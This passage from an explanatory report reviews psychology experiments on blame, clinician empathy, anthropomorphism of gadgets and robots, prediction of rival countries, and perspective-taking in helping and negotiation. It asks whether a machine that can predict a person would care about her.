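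In one study, 46 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick, either one rejecting free will or one on an unrelated topic. They then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first undergo two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and the lawyers on both sides agreed that locking him up any longer would not deter other people. The students recommended how many years, if any, he should spend in prison after the treatment. Those who had read the passage against free will recommended about five years, and the others recommended about ten.

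For another study, the team wrote two mock popular-science articles. They described brain-imaging research suggesting that actions can occur independently of conscious intentions, and didn't mention free will or responsibility. The 88 students read either these or articles about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain blamed the killer less (5.5 versus 6.0 on a seven-point scale) and recommended shorter sentences. The lower blame statistically accounted for part of the reduction in sentences.

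Shariff and colleagues also surveyed students on the first and last days of a ten-week neuroscience course. The punishments they recommended fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. Punishments also fell among geography students, from 3.3 to 3.1, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance. So this study provides little evidence that learning neuroscience made students more lenient.

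The other two experiments were small, and later work has made them less convincing. Across nine pooled experiments on how weakening belief in free will affects punishment, the average effect size was only −0.15, and the true effect could easily be zero. Evidence that a particular offender has a biological abnormality therefore seems to reduce blame more reliably than a general argument about free will, although such evidence doesn't always reduce blame.

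Even if the wish to punish weakens, people may not care more about offenders. Shariff and colleagues didn't ask whether their students felt sorry for the killer.

### Less warmth from clinicians

Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, measured something close to what this report calls empathic concern. They recruited US psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians, 132 for one study and 105 for another. Each clinician read about four imaginary patients, two with each of two disorders. The disorders were schizophrenia and social phobia in the first study, and depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder in the second. For each disorder, the clinician read an explanation based on genes and the brain for one patient and an explanation based on life history for the other.

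The clinicians then rated how well each of 18 adjectives described their feelings toward the patient. Six of these, including "warm", "compassionate" and "sympathetic", measured empathy. Another six, including "upset" and "disturbed", measured the clinician's own distress. In both studies, clinicians reported less empathy for patients whose symptoms had a biological explanation. This was true of both medical doctors and other clinicians, though the doctors reported less empathy overall.

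Explanations of real patients rarely involve only biology or only life history, so Lebowitz and Ahn ran a third study, with 106 clinicians, in which every explanation included both but one predominated. Clinicians again felt less empathy when biology predominated.

Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that this could be a form of dehumanisation. A clinician who explains a woman's panic by her genes and neurotransmitters may come to see her as a set of interacting parts instead of a person. He may also think that something permanent in her brain makes her different from normal people. The team didn't test these explanations directly, but found that the two kinds of explanation were usually about equally distressing to read. So clinicians probably didn't feel more for the patients whose symptoms were explained by their life histories just because those stories were more upsetting.

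These studies can't show that biological explanations reduced anyone's empathy, because no clinician judged a patient without an explanation. Learning about a brain abnormality might have left clinicians' empathy unchanged, while learning about a patient's past increased it. Lebowitz and Ahn left out a no-explanation condition because a clinician who reads an explanation also has more information about the patient, and that extra information could have caused any difference.

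A life history is a causal explanation too. Suppose the machine finds that the schoolteacher sleeps badly because her brother has been ringing late at night to ask for money. This explains her insomnia by past events, just as an account of her stress hormones would, and it might predict her next bad night equally well. The machine also learns what is troubling her. The clinicians' answers therefore suggest that the kind of causal explanation affects concern for patients. They don't show that explaining people by causes reduces concern, since both groups of patients were explained by causes.

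The philosopher Sera Schwarz argues in *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation* that this happens because each kind of explanation also conveys what sort of problem someone has and which responses would be appropriate. A clinician who thinks of depression as a fault in the brain looks for a way to correct it, while one who thinks of it as a reaction to a divorce may want to hear about the divorce. In line with this, Lebowitz and Ahn's clinicians expected psychotherapy to work less well for patients whose symptoms were explained biologically, and expected medication to work better for every disorder except schizophrenia.

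Judges and clinicians may also have responded differently because of their jobs. A judge has to decide how much to blame someone for a crime, whereas the imaginary patients had done nothing wrong, so there was less blame to remove. Lebowitz and Ahn didn't measure blame. The clinicians may also have blamed the patients less, while some other effect of the biological explanation outweighed that change.

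### Less blame, more fear

Researchers studying stigma have measured blame together with other attitudes. *The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) pooled 28 experiments on biological explanations of psychological problems. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) pooled seven experiments on brain-based explanations. A positive number in the table means a biological explanation increased the attitude.

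| Attitude | Biological explanations in general (Kvaale and colleagues) | Brain explanations (Loughman and Haslam) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24, not significant |
| Seeing the person as dangerous | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Wanting to keep a distance | no typical effect | 0.22 |

All these effects are small or fairly small, and Kvaale and colleagues warn that the one on danger may partly reflect publication bias. Each figure for brain explanations comes from only three to five experiments, and the one for blame is uncertain enough to be compatible with the same reduction that Kvaale and colleagues found. Every experiment on brain explanations compared them with psychosocial ones, so these experiments lack the baseline that the clinician studies also lacked.

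Still, the pattern fits the German judges. People may blame a man less for what his biology makes him do, but they may still not want to live next door to him. Loughman and Haslam's main explanation is that people tend to think of a biological cause as a fixed inner essence. On this view, a man's illness is permanent and makes him a different kind of being from his neighbours.

They also consider an explanation based on control. People who hear that a man's brain is faulty may infer that he can't control himself and so might do anything. On this account, people fear him because they don't know what he will do next. A machine that could predict him wouldn't have that reason to fear him. It might know that he is harmless, or dangerous only on the rare occasions when he stops taking his medication. People in these experiments learn that behaviour has a biological cause, which is very different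 from being able to predict it.

Expecting a condition to be permanent could reduce the help a person gets, even when the prediction is accurate. A clinician who is wrongly pessimistic may give up on someone who would have recovered. A machine that correctly foresees that a man will never recover might put its effort into people it can help more. This could be a reasonable way to divide limited help, and it doesn't require the machine to care any less about him.

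### When less agency makes someone seem more vulnerable

The dehumanisation account implies that a person who seems less like an agent will receive less concern. Gray and Wegner's typecasting hypothesis predicts the opposite, because it holds that the more people see someone as an agent, the less they see them as a patient. In the series of experiments that included Sam and the broken glass, Gray and Wegner found that people were willing to inflict more pain on someone who does good than on someone who does nothing. If people think the capable and heroic can tolerate more pain, they should give more protection to someone who seems helpless.

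If this hypothesis is right, a biological explanation should reduce blame and make the person seem more sensitive to harm. The lower blame in Kvaale's experiments fits this, but the clinicians' lower empathy doesn't fit easily.

One way to reconcile them is to consider whether each explanation presents the person as a patient, someone to whom things are done. Typecasting concerns the roles of agent and patient, which people take when one of them does something to another. A story about someone's childhood often includes somebody who hurt or neglected them, which clearly makes them a patient. For example, readers who learn about Robert Harris's childhood begin to see him as a victim. An explanation based on a neurotransmitter doesn't describe anyone harming the person, so it may make them seem less of an agent without making readers think about what they have suffered.

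Alternatively, the biological explanation may reduce perceived agency and perceived experience together. If people see minds on a single scale, as Tzelios and colleagues found, a patient who seems like a mechanism may also seem to feel less. Researchers could test this by asking clinicians how much pain they think each patient can feel. When a patient seems less in control, the ratings should rise if typecasting is right and fall if clinicians think of the patient as a machine.

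### Telling people that free will is an illusion

Some researchers have worried that a deterministic view of people would make them behave worse. In 2008, Vohs and Schooler reported that people who read Crick's passage against free will, or statements with the same message, cheated more on a test. In 2009, Baumeister and colleagues reported that weakening people's belief in free will made them less helpful and more aggressive. They also found that people who already believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help.

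These results could have little to do with how people see one another. Someone who reads that his choices are an illusion may take this as an excuse to look at the answers. He would be thinking about his own responsibility, and might care about others as much as before. Refusing help and acting aggressively suggest a loss of concern more strongly, but the same excuse could explain them.

Caspar and colleagues (2017) found an effect in the other direction. Participants could earn a small sum by giving another participant a real electric shock. Women who had first read a text defending determinism gave fewer shocks, but the text did not have this effect on men. An effect found in only one sex needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it does show that not all the experiments support the fear.

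Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, looked for the link in people's existing beliefs. They ran four online studies with a total of 921 Americans, who first filled in questionnaires about free will. In the first study, participants could then give some or all of a ten-cent bonus to the American Red Cross. In the others, they chose between different ways to split money with a charity. In three of the studies, participants also rolled a die in private and reported the number, which determined a bonus. The researchers couldn't detect individual lies, but if people who reject free will lied more, they would, as a group, report suspiciously lucky rolls.

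Belief in free will did not correlate significantly with generosity (−0.06) or cheating (−0.03). The tasks could detect differences in character, since people who said that being moral was central to who they were gave more (0.17) and cheated less (−0.16). These correlations can't show what would happen if someone's belief changed. Crone and Levy tried to change participants' belief in one study but didn't succeed.

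Psychologists have since pooled 145 experiments meant to change belief in free will or determinism, 95 of them unpublished. The manipulations reduced belief in free will by 0.29 and increased belief in determinism by 0.17, measured on the same scale as the effects on stigma. The changes in belief were larger when participants had to summarise or rewrite the message straight after reading it, and smaller when researchers measured beliefs at the end of the session.

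The effects on behaviour were much less convincing. Across 23 experiments, people appeared to behave more antisocially after their belief in free will was challenged, with an estimated effect of 0.33. The measures included cheating and refusing help, but also prejudice and blaming victims. However, the effect appeared mostly in small experiments, and the large ones tended to find nothing. This would be expected if small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking. Correcting for this reduced the estimated effect to zero. In the unpublished experiments alone, it was 0.15, which wasn't statistically significant.

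The effect on antisocial behaviour was no larger in the experiments where researchers confirmed a change in belief than in the rest. This counts against the objection that the experiments didn't change behaviour because they didn't change belief. The pooled evidence doesn't prove that there is no effect, because there were few experiments on any one kind of behaviour. But there is no good evidence that reading a passage against free will makes people treat others worse, or that it makes them kinder to criminals.

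The fear that seeing people as determined will erode decency therefore has little experimental support. Decency could still erode over years. The slightly weaker belief in free will that a student gets from reading Crick for ten minutes is unlikely to undo a lifetime of caring about friends. An agent that had always seen people as determined might never have learned to care about them, and these experiments can't test that.

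The experiments also can't test what happens when other people become predictable. Twelve of the pooled experiments measured agreement with statements such as "People's futures cannot be predicted", and participants who had read that free will is an illusion agreed about as much as other participants did.

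## Experiments: trying to predict others and seeing minds in them

Psychologists have also run experiments that vary how predictable something is, usually a gadget or robot rather than a person, to learn why people treat cars and computers as if they had minds. Their main theory is that people ascribe minds partly because doing so helps them predict behavior. If so, someone who no longer needs the idea of a mind to make predictions might stop noticing the mind.

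### Why people treat machines as having minds

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out this theory of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing humanlike intentions, emotions or other characteristics to things that aren't human. According to the theory, people do this more when something reminds them of a human, when they lack company, and when they want to understand and predict what the thing will do. Psychologists call the wish to predict and control one's surroundings effectance motivation. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a driver who doesn't think about her car on most mornings, when it starts, but gets angry with it, as if it had a mind, on the day it won't start.

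Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests several ways in which ascribing a mind to something could help people understand and predict it. Ascribing intentions can help them see a pattern in a jumble of movements. In 1944, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed 30 people an animation of shapes moving around a screen, and all but one described it as a human drama. People also understand unfamiliar things by comparing them with what they know best, which is themselves. Once they have ascribed beliefs and desires to something, they can use these to predict its behavior, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

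Waytz then asks whether, conversely, people who already have all the control and predictability they want see less mind in others. He leaves this for future research, but cites experiments by Gruenfeld and colleagues in which people in powerful roles were more likely to treat others as means to an end. But having power over people is different from being able to predict them. A manager may ignore what her staff think because they have to do what she says anyway, and she may predict them much worse than they predict her.

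### Unpredictable gadgets and a dollar for each correct guess

In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether unpredictability makes people see more of a mind in something. The blog post *Object Thinking* (2012) describes their six experiments one by one.

In the simplest study, people reported how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own, or beliefs and desires. People whose computers went wrong more often attributed more of a mind to them. This is only a correlation, and someone who already thinks her laptop has intentions may remember its crashes better.

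In the next experiment, everyone read about the same gadgets. Each gadget had two descriptions in which it did the same thing, but only one made its behaviour seem under the user's control. Participants answered questions about whether the gadgets had emotions, as well as intentions, free will and consciousness. They saw more mind in the gadgets that seemed harder to control.

People say a shopping trolley with a bad wheel has "a mind of its own" without meaning it literally. To check whether participants were only using a figure of speech, the team repeated the gadget experiment in a brain scanner. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions people use to think about other people's minds, especially the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. A region associated with seeing living things move did not respond. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in such things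 "may not be mere metaphor". But people also use a similar network to imagine themselves in other situations, so the scans don't prove that anyone believed a gadget could think.

In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to ask yes-or-no questions of a robot that answered yes and no equally often, one that mostly said yes, or one that mostly said no. Participants saw more mind in the robot with balanced answers, and how much they liked the robot didn't explain this. Random assignment makes this better evidence of a causal effect than the computer survey. But a robot that varies its answers may also seem to be considering each question, so some of the effect could come from apparent attention instead of unpredictability.

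The researchers also varied how much people wanted to predict a robot. Participants watched videos of it starting a task but not finishing, and chose what it would do next from a set of options. Some were offered $1 for each correct answer. Participants rated the robot before finding out whether they were right, and those offered money saw more mind in it. Both groups had seen the same behaviour, so the robot can't have been less predictable for one of them. The money may have made people want to understand the robot, or just made them watch it more closely.

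The last experiment tested whether ascribing a mind makes something seem more predictable. Participants watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock that moves around, and some animated shapes. The researchers told them to describe two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Nobody checked whether their predictions were more accurate, and Waytz says it is unclear whether treating something as human gives people real mastery of it or only the illusion of control.

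### Mixed results in later studies

Eyssel and colleagues (2011) told some people that they would interact with a robot, and described it as either predictable or unpredictable. Waytz reports that participants who expected to meet the unpredictable robot saw it as more humanlike than did those who expected the predictable one or no robot. They were also more willing to accept it.

*The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) found no evidence that unpredictability makes a physical robot seem more human. In the study, 54 people made head movements with a robot. In one session, the person and the robot moved in step, and in the other they avoided copying each other. The robot led for half of the participants and followed for the other half. If the hypothesis were right, a robot that copied every movement should have seemed less human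 than one that did something else, but neither the questionnaires nor the amount of money people gave the robot showed this.

But moving in step could also make a robot seem more like oneself, and therefore more human. The experiment was designed to test these two ideas against each other, so if both are right, their effects may have cancelled out. The researchers also say their design may have been poor. The result therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that the effect isn't easy to produce.

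In *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024) surveyed 289 people in the UK about the coronavirus. People more inclined to anthropomorphise were less uncertain about how the pandemic would go. This seems to contradict the gadget experiments, in which people saw more mind in less predictable things. But both findings make sense if uncertainty leads people to see a mind in something, and seeing one then makes them feel less uncertain.

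Research on robots offers some further support. *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) found signs that people are especially likely to explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions when it breaks social norms. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review of 134 experiments, also concludes that the three-factor theory fits the evidence better than the idea that people respond only to a robot's appearance. However, the reviewers didn't search the literature systematically, and they warn that studies measure anthropomorphism in very different ways.

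People also tend to treat something better when they see more mind in it. In Heijnen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the robot as more human gave it more money. Chicago Booth reports that people who anthropomorphise more are more likely to think it would be wrong to destroy Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It also describes an experiment in which coffee-shop customers gave more to a tree-planting campaign when the poster showed a tree with eyes, a mouth and the words "Save me!" than when it showed a plain tree and "Save trees!". Presumably few of those customers believed the tree was really asking for help, so something can attract concern just by looking as if it has a mind.

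### Predicting a country or befriending it

*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (Waytz and Young, 2014) provides the most direct evidence on prediction and moral concern. It compared people trying to predict a rival country with people trying to befriend it. Waytz and Young expected the first group to attend more to the country's agency (its capacity to plan and intend) and the second to attend more to its experience (its capacity to feel).

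In the first experiment, 77 Americans imagined working for a government agency that dealt with an enemy country. Some had to predict what the country would do next, "for strategic purposes", and others had to establish an alliance with it. They ranked six mental capacities by how important it was to consider them. Both groups ranked agency above experience, but the predictors favored it more strongly. In a second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between task forces studying the enemy's agency and its experience. Predictors gave about $66 million to the study of agency, and the others gave about $60 million.

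The third experiment, with 306 people, was about China, which the instructions described as having a tense relationship with the United States. Participants again took on one of the two tasks and said whether it was more important to study China's agency or its experience. They then imagined a trade war that harmed citizens of both countries and increased military threats from both sides. They answered two questions about how much China should be blamed and punished, and two about how much it deserved "moral care and concern" and how far it was a victim. The researchers averaged the last two answers into a score for moral rights.

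In the fourth experiment, participants suggested five ways for the United States either to predict and outsmart Iran or to find common ground with it, then rated Iran's capacities and character. The table gives the main results from these two experiments, all on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Asked to predict | Asked to befriend |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on China's experience rather than its agency | 3.06 | 3.89 |
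| China's moral rights | 3.54 | 3.93 |
| China's moral responsibility | 4.39 | 4.21 |
| Iran's capacity for experience | 4.22 | 4.63 |
| Iran's capacity for agency | 5.38 | 5.31 |
| Iran's trustworthiness | 2.58 | 3.23 |

The people asked to predict China gave it a lower score for moral rights, with an effect size of 0.33. The differences in responsibility and in ratings of Iran's agency could easily be due to chance, and the difference in ratings of Iran's experience was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the predictors didn't clearly see these countries as more capable of planning or more to blame. The clearer differences were in China's moral rights and in how far they trusted Iran.

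These results are hard to apply to individual people. Waytz and Young note that people more readily ascribe plans than feelings to groups. China can't feel pain, although each of its citizens can. Someone may give "China" a low score for moral care because she is thinking of its government, and still be horrified if a Chinese child gets hurt. The score also includes whether she sees China as a victim, which depends partly on who she thinks started the trade war.

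The experiments also had no neutral group. Trying to predict China may have lowered people's concern for it, or trying to befriend China may have raised it. Both tasks may even have raised concern, with befriending raising it more. In the experiment with the $1 payments, people who wanted to predict a robot saw more mind in it, and Waytz and Young acknowledge that earlier studies found similar effects of both motives on perceived agency and perceived experience. A third group that answered the moral questions without doing either task would help to distinguish these possibilities.

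It is also unclear whether attention to agency explains the difference in moral ratings. If it did, participants who focused more on China's agency should have given it a lower moral rights score, but the two were not significantly correlated. Waytz and Young suggest that the motive may affect attention and moral judgment separately; people preparing to outwit a rival may just like it less.

That possibility matters because the instructions asked for a particular kind of prediction. In the Iran experiment, participants had to think about gaining "mastery and control" over a competitor. A night nurse trying to predict which patients will wake up in pain also wants to be accurate, but she has to think about what the patients feel. Psychologists have separately tested how cooperation and competition change the effects of taking another person's perspective.

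### Wanting to predict, being able to, and finding someone simple

These studies tend not to distinguish between wanting to predict something, being able to predict it, and finding it simple. A weather forecaster may want to predict storms and be good at it without thinking they are simple. The distinction matters for the machine that can predict nearly everything the schoolteacher does.

The $1 payments and the tasks about China changed how much people wanted to predict, but not how well they could. A machine that can already predict the teacher very well might want to do so because her choices affect its plans or because someone has told it to, or it might hardly ever use the ability. If it does want to predict her, the experiments suggest that this could make it more attentive to her mind, or at least to her plans, depending on what it wants the predictions for.

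The robot that mostly said no was easy to predict because its behaviour was simple. If a robot says no nine times out of ten, anyone who always guesses "no" will be right 90% of the time without thinking about what it wants. This method wouldn't work on the teacher. To be right about her 90% of the time, the machine has to keep track of her mother's illness, the pension that comes with one of the jobs, and what she told her brother last week. It might still find her simple compared with itself, but its accuracy would come from representing her in great detail.

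The experiments are weakest at testing the effect of the ability to predict, which the machine is certain to have. An experiment by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz describes, comes closest. Participants watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who operated the magnet could predict the movements, and they described the marbles as having intentions significantly less often than those who didn't operate it. But the operators also knew exactly why the marbles moved, and that the marbles weren't choosing to. This knowledge, rather than the ability to predict, could explain why they rarely mentioned intentions.

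A better test would keep the target the same and change only how well people can predict it. Everyone could watch the same robot give the same varied answers, but half would see each answer on a screen before the robot gave it. If the ability to predict makes people see less mind, this half should rate the robot as less humanlike. Another group could learn to predict the answers by finding out what the robot was trying to achieve, and they might become just as accurate but see more mind in it. In the 2010 experiment with the dog and the alarm clock, people felt better able to predict things after describing them in human terms, so people can feel able to predict something without seeing it as mindless.

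This also weakens the suggestion that an agent will stop noticing a mind once it can predict it successfully. The teacher's situation changes every day, so the machine has to keep making new predictions about her. If it does this by working out what she is worried about, it can't stop representing her worries without getting worse at prediction, unless it has another method that works as well.

Experience with robots gives another reason to doubt the suggestion. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* cites a study in which people who had interacted more with robots were less inclined to anthropomorphise them. The reviewers explain that people start by treating a robot like a human and rely less on this comparison as they learn how robots behave. A machine with extensive experience of humans might likewise stop relying on comparisons with itself. But people may be learning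 that a robot has no feelings, whereas a machine that learned about the teacher in the same way would have plenty of evidence that she does.

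## Experiments: taking another's perspective in cooperation and in competition

The volunteers who tried to predict China and Iran were also trying to outwit a rival, so it is hard to tell whether prediction or rivalry reduced their goodwill. Experiments on perspective-taking, or deliberately imagining a situation from another person's point of view, help separate the two effects. Depending on the experiment, participants imagine the thoughts or feelings of a stranger who needs help or of someone who wants the same money, fish or chocolate as they do.

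### Helping Carol

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has used perspective-taking to study why people help one another. In an experiment he published with Miho Toi in 1982, students listened to a recorded interview with Carol, a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in a course. The researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to listen objectively, then gave them a chance to help her catch up. They also varied how easy it would be to avoid Carol after refusing, by leading some students to expect her in class and others to expect that she would study at home.

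This was meant to distinguish concern from discomfort. Someone who helps only because Carol's story upsets him can get the same relief by forgetting about her, which is easier if he will never meet her. According to the summary in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help* (Oster, 1991), students in both groups helped at a high rate when Carol was hard to avoid, but only those who felt empathy for her did so when she was easy to avoid.

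An earlier experiment by Batson's group found a similar pattern, but it varied how much the sufferer seemed like the participant instead of using perspective-taking instructions. Participants watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* reports that when participants were free to leave, 91% of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to swap, compared with 18% of those who thought she was unlike them. When leaving was difficult, 62% of those who thought she was unlike them offered.

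Batson and Shaw (1991) argue in *Evidence for Altruism* that compassion requires both noticing that someone is in need and taking that person's perspective. An observer can pay close attention to someone's need and remain dispassionate. People take another's perspective because someone asks them to, because they have been through something similar, or because they are attached to the person, as parents are to a child. On this theory, a machine that predicts the schoolteacher's sleepless nights has met only the first condition. Predicting them does not require the machine to consider how they affect her the way a friend would.

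Other psychologists doubt that Batson's helpers acted for Carol's sake, since the helpers may have wanted to feel good about themselves. The effect of the instructions is also not completely reliable. When Oster repeated the listening part of the experiment, students who imagined Carol's feelings did not report significantly more empathy than those in the other group. Hearing about Carol did make students feel more empathy than hearing another student talk about a hobby.

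Oster then ran a second study without perspective-taking instructions. When Carol was easy to avoid, students with a strong sense of personal obligation were more likely to help her than students without one. A sense of duty can therefore produce the same pattern of helping as compassion, and an agent that felt nothing for the teacher might still help her on principle.

### What staying objective does to concern

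When people who imagine Carol's feelings report more concern than people who stay objective, the instruction to imagine could have raised concern, or the instruction to stay objective could have lowered it. McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and two co-authors (2020) tried to find out which in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* They collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including some with a group that had no special instructions. In almost all the comparisons, participants rated how sympathetic, compassionate or tender they felt toward a real person in distress. A positive effect size in the table means the first group in the comparison reported more concern.

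| Groups | Comparisons | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other's feelings, against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| No instructions, against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagining the other's feelings, against no instructions | 18 | 0.08, not significant |

So most of the difference seems to come from people suppressing their concern when they try to be objective. Imagining the other person's perspective adds little, because people given no instructions already feel concern.

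The largest figure is probably too high. More of those 107 comparisons gave statistically significant results than one would expect from such small experiments, which suggests publication bias. McAuliffe and colleagues' corrected estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, depending on the correction method. The other two figures were more robust. Estimates of the effect of staying objective ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, although the harshest correction made the effect statistically uncertain, and estimates for imagining were all 0.10 or lower.

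Trying to stay objective didn't remove people's concern altogether. In one large experiment, people rated their concern on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.67 for those given no instructions and 5.07 for those who tried to stay objective. McAuliffe and colleagues warn against reading too much into positions on such a scale, but an average of 5.07 doesn't suggest indifference.

The pooled experiments suggest that ordinary people start out concerned for others and lose some of that concern by holding back. They give little evidence that imagining someone's feelings raises concern well above its usual level, so they give little support for the hope that a machine would grow fonder of the teacher as it modelled her feelings in more detail. A human analyst who forecasts people's behaviour all day and tries to stay objective may lose concern in this way. A machine may have no concern to hold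 back, in which case its detachment would have a different cause and ending it might not make the machine any more concerned.

The effect of imagining another's perspective is less clear for an agent that starts with little concern. McAuliffe and colleagues cite experiments in which it worked mainly for people who were less agreeable or less empathetic than average, but it did not evoke normal empathy in the highly psychopathic prisoners whom Decety and colleagues scanned. Nearly all the participants in the pooled experiments were also responding to a single victim who seemed to deserve help and whom they had no reason to fear or compete with.

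### Negotiating over a petrol station

Knowing an opponent's thoughts is useful whether or not one cares about the opponent. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), 152 business students negotiated in pairs over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could agree on a lower price if the buyer also offered the seller a job.

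Some buyers were told to work out the seller's thoughts and interests. Others tried to understand the seller's feelings, and a control group concentrated on their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer considered the seller's thoughts, 54% when the buyer considered feelings, and 39% in the control group. Only the difference between 76% and 39% was statistically significant. Sellers, however, were most satisfied with how they had been treated when the buyer considered their feelings, giving a rating of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 when the buyer considered their thoughts and 5.0 in the control group.

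In another experiment, 146 students played job candidates and recruiters, who had to agree on eight issues, each worth points to both sides. The candidate could gain up to 4,000 points from a bigger bonus, while the recruiter would lose only 1,600, and for holidays it was the other way round. A recruiter who realised this could give way on the bonus and hold firm on holidays, leaving both better off than if they split the difference on every issue. This time the recruiters received the instructions.

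| What the recruiter considered | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 |
| The candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 |
| The candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 |

Recruiters who considered the candidate's thoughts did better than the control group, and so did the candidates they faced. Recruiters who considered the candidate's feelings seem to have conceded most of the gains to the candidate, although their own lower score could be due to chance.

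Galinsky and colleagues didn't measure whether any recruiter cared about the candidate. The candidates may have benefited simply because the recruiters found a trade that suited both sides. Like the indifferent shop in the earlier model, a machine that bargained with the teacher could leave her better off without giving her interests any weight.

Later experiments have also found that perspective-taking improves negotiations in which thinking only of oneself does harm. But in *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) question whether negotiators do better because they understand the other side more accurately. Considering the other person's position might just make negotiators more willing to cooperate, or remind them to use what they already know.

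### Taking more while thinking it fair to take less

Perspective-taking can also make people more selfish. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) studied how people divide a scarce resource. In one experiment, described in Program on Negotiation's *When we expect selfish behavior*, participants in a baking contest had to share a supply of high-quality chocolate chips. Some considered only how much it would be fair for them to take, while others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. The second group thought a smaller share would be fair for themselves but took more chips than the first group.

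The researchers' explanation is that people who think about others' points of view expect them to be greedy, and take more to avoid losing out. So these bakers acted more selfishly even though their idea of fairness was less selfish. This is a small example of the difference between the two questions about the machine, since the bakers recognised a reason to take less but didn't act on it.

Epley's *Be Mindwise* (2014), an excerpt from his book *Mindwise*, describes a similar experiment based on the overfishing of cod in the North Atlantic. Four people each represented a different fishing group. Any one group would gain by catching more, but the stock would collapse if they all did. They discussed the problem for 25 minutes, then each decided how much to catch the following year. Some of them first considered what each of the others would think was fair. This made them more distrustful and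 more selfish, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

Competition seems to be an important part of the explanation. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, say that perspective-taking may prompt cynical expectations, particularly when people are competing. In *From Glue to Gasoline*, Pierce and colleagues (2013) compared people who took someone's perspective in cooperative and competitive settings. They found that the setting changed how perspective-taking affected unethical behaviour, including underhand negotiating tactics, deceiving a partner and cheating on an anagram task. They call perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" because it encourages people who are cooperating to help each other, but makes competitors so worried about being exploited that they act unethically first.

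A person who cheats out of fear may still care about the person they cheat. Someone might regret deceiving a colleague but do it because they expect the colleague to deceive them. The colleague is still worse off, even if the cheat carefully considered his point of view.

Taking another's perspective can have unpleasant effects even when people are cooperating. In *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman asked people who had co-written academic articles how much of the work they had done. Some first listed their co-authors and thought about what each had contributed. Across this and three other experiments, considering everyone's work left major contributors less satisfied, and less keen to work with the group again, than minor contributors. This was especially true in cooperative groups. For example, someone who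 wrote most of a paper may become less happy with her co-authors when she considers how little they did.

The petrol station negotiation shows that perspective-taking can help both people even when their interests conflict, as the buyer's and seller's did over price. But the buyer couldn't get the station without the seller's agreement, whereas a baker could take extra chips without asking anyone. These were different experiments, so comparing them can't establish that the power to refuse explains the different results. If it does, the teacher would have more to fear from a machine that could take things from her without her consent than from one that needed it, even if both understood her equally well.

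### Imagining compared with asking

People in these experiments may not have become better at predicting others when they took their perspective. Eyal and colleagues described some tests of social judgment to 336 people, and about two thirds expected perspective-taking to improve performance. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent improvement. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, and predict what their spouses liked. Perspective-taking slightly reduced accuracy overall, and it sometimes made people more confident.

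Epley gives figures for one of these experiments, with 104 couples. One partner predicted the other's answers to twenty questions, such as whether the family was too heavily in debt. Those who simply guessed were wrong by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Others first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to imagine the partner's perspective, and they were wrong by an average of 1.7 points. The correlation between predictions and real answers was also lower in this second group, at 0.39 compared with 0.5.

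A third group talked through the questions with their partners before making their predictions. They weren't allowed to take notes, and the partners didn't give numerical answers, but the group's errors were about half as large as those of people who guessed. But the group was hardly more confident than the others, so people may not realise how much they would learn by asking.

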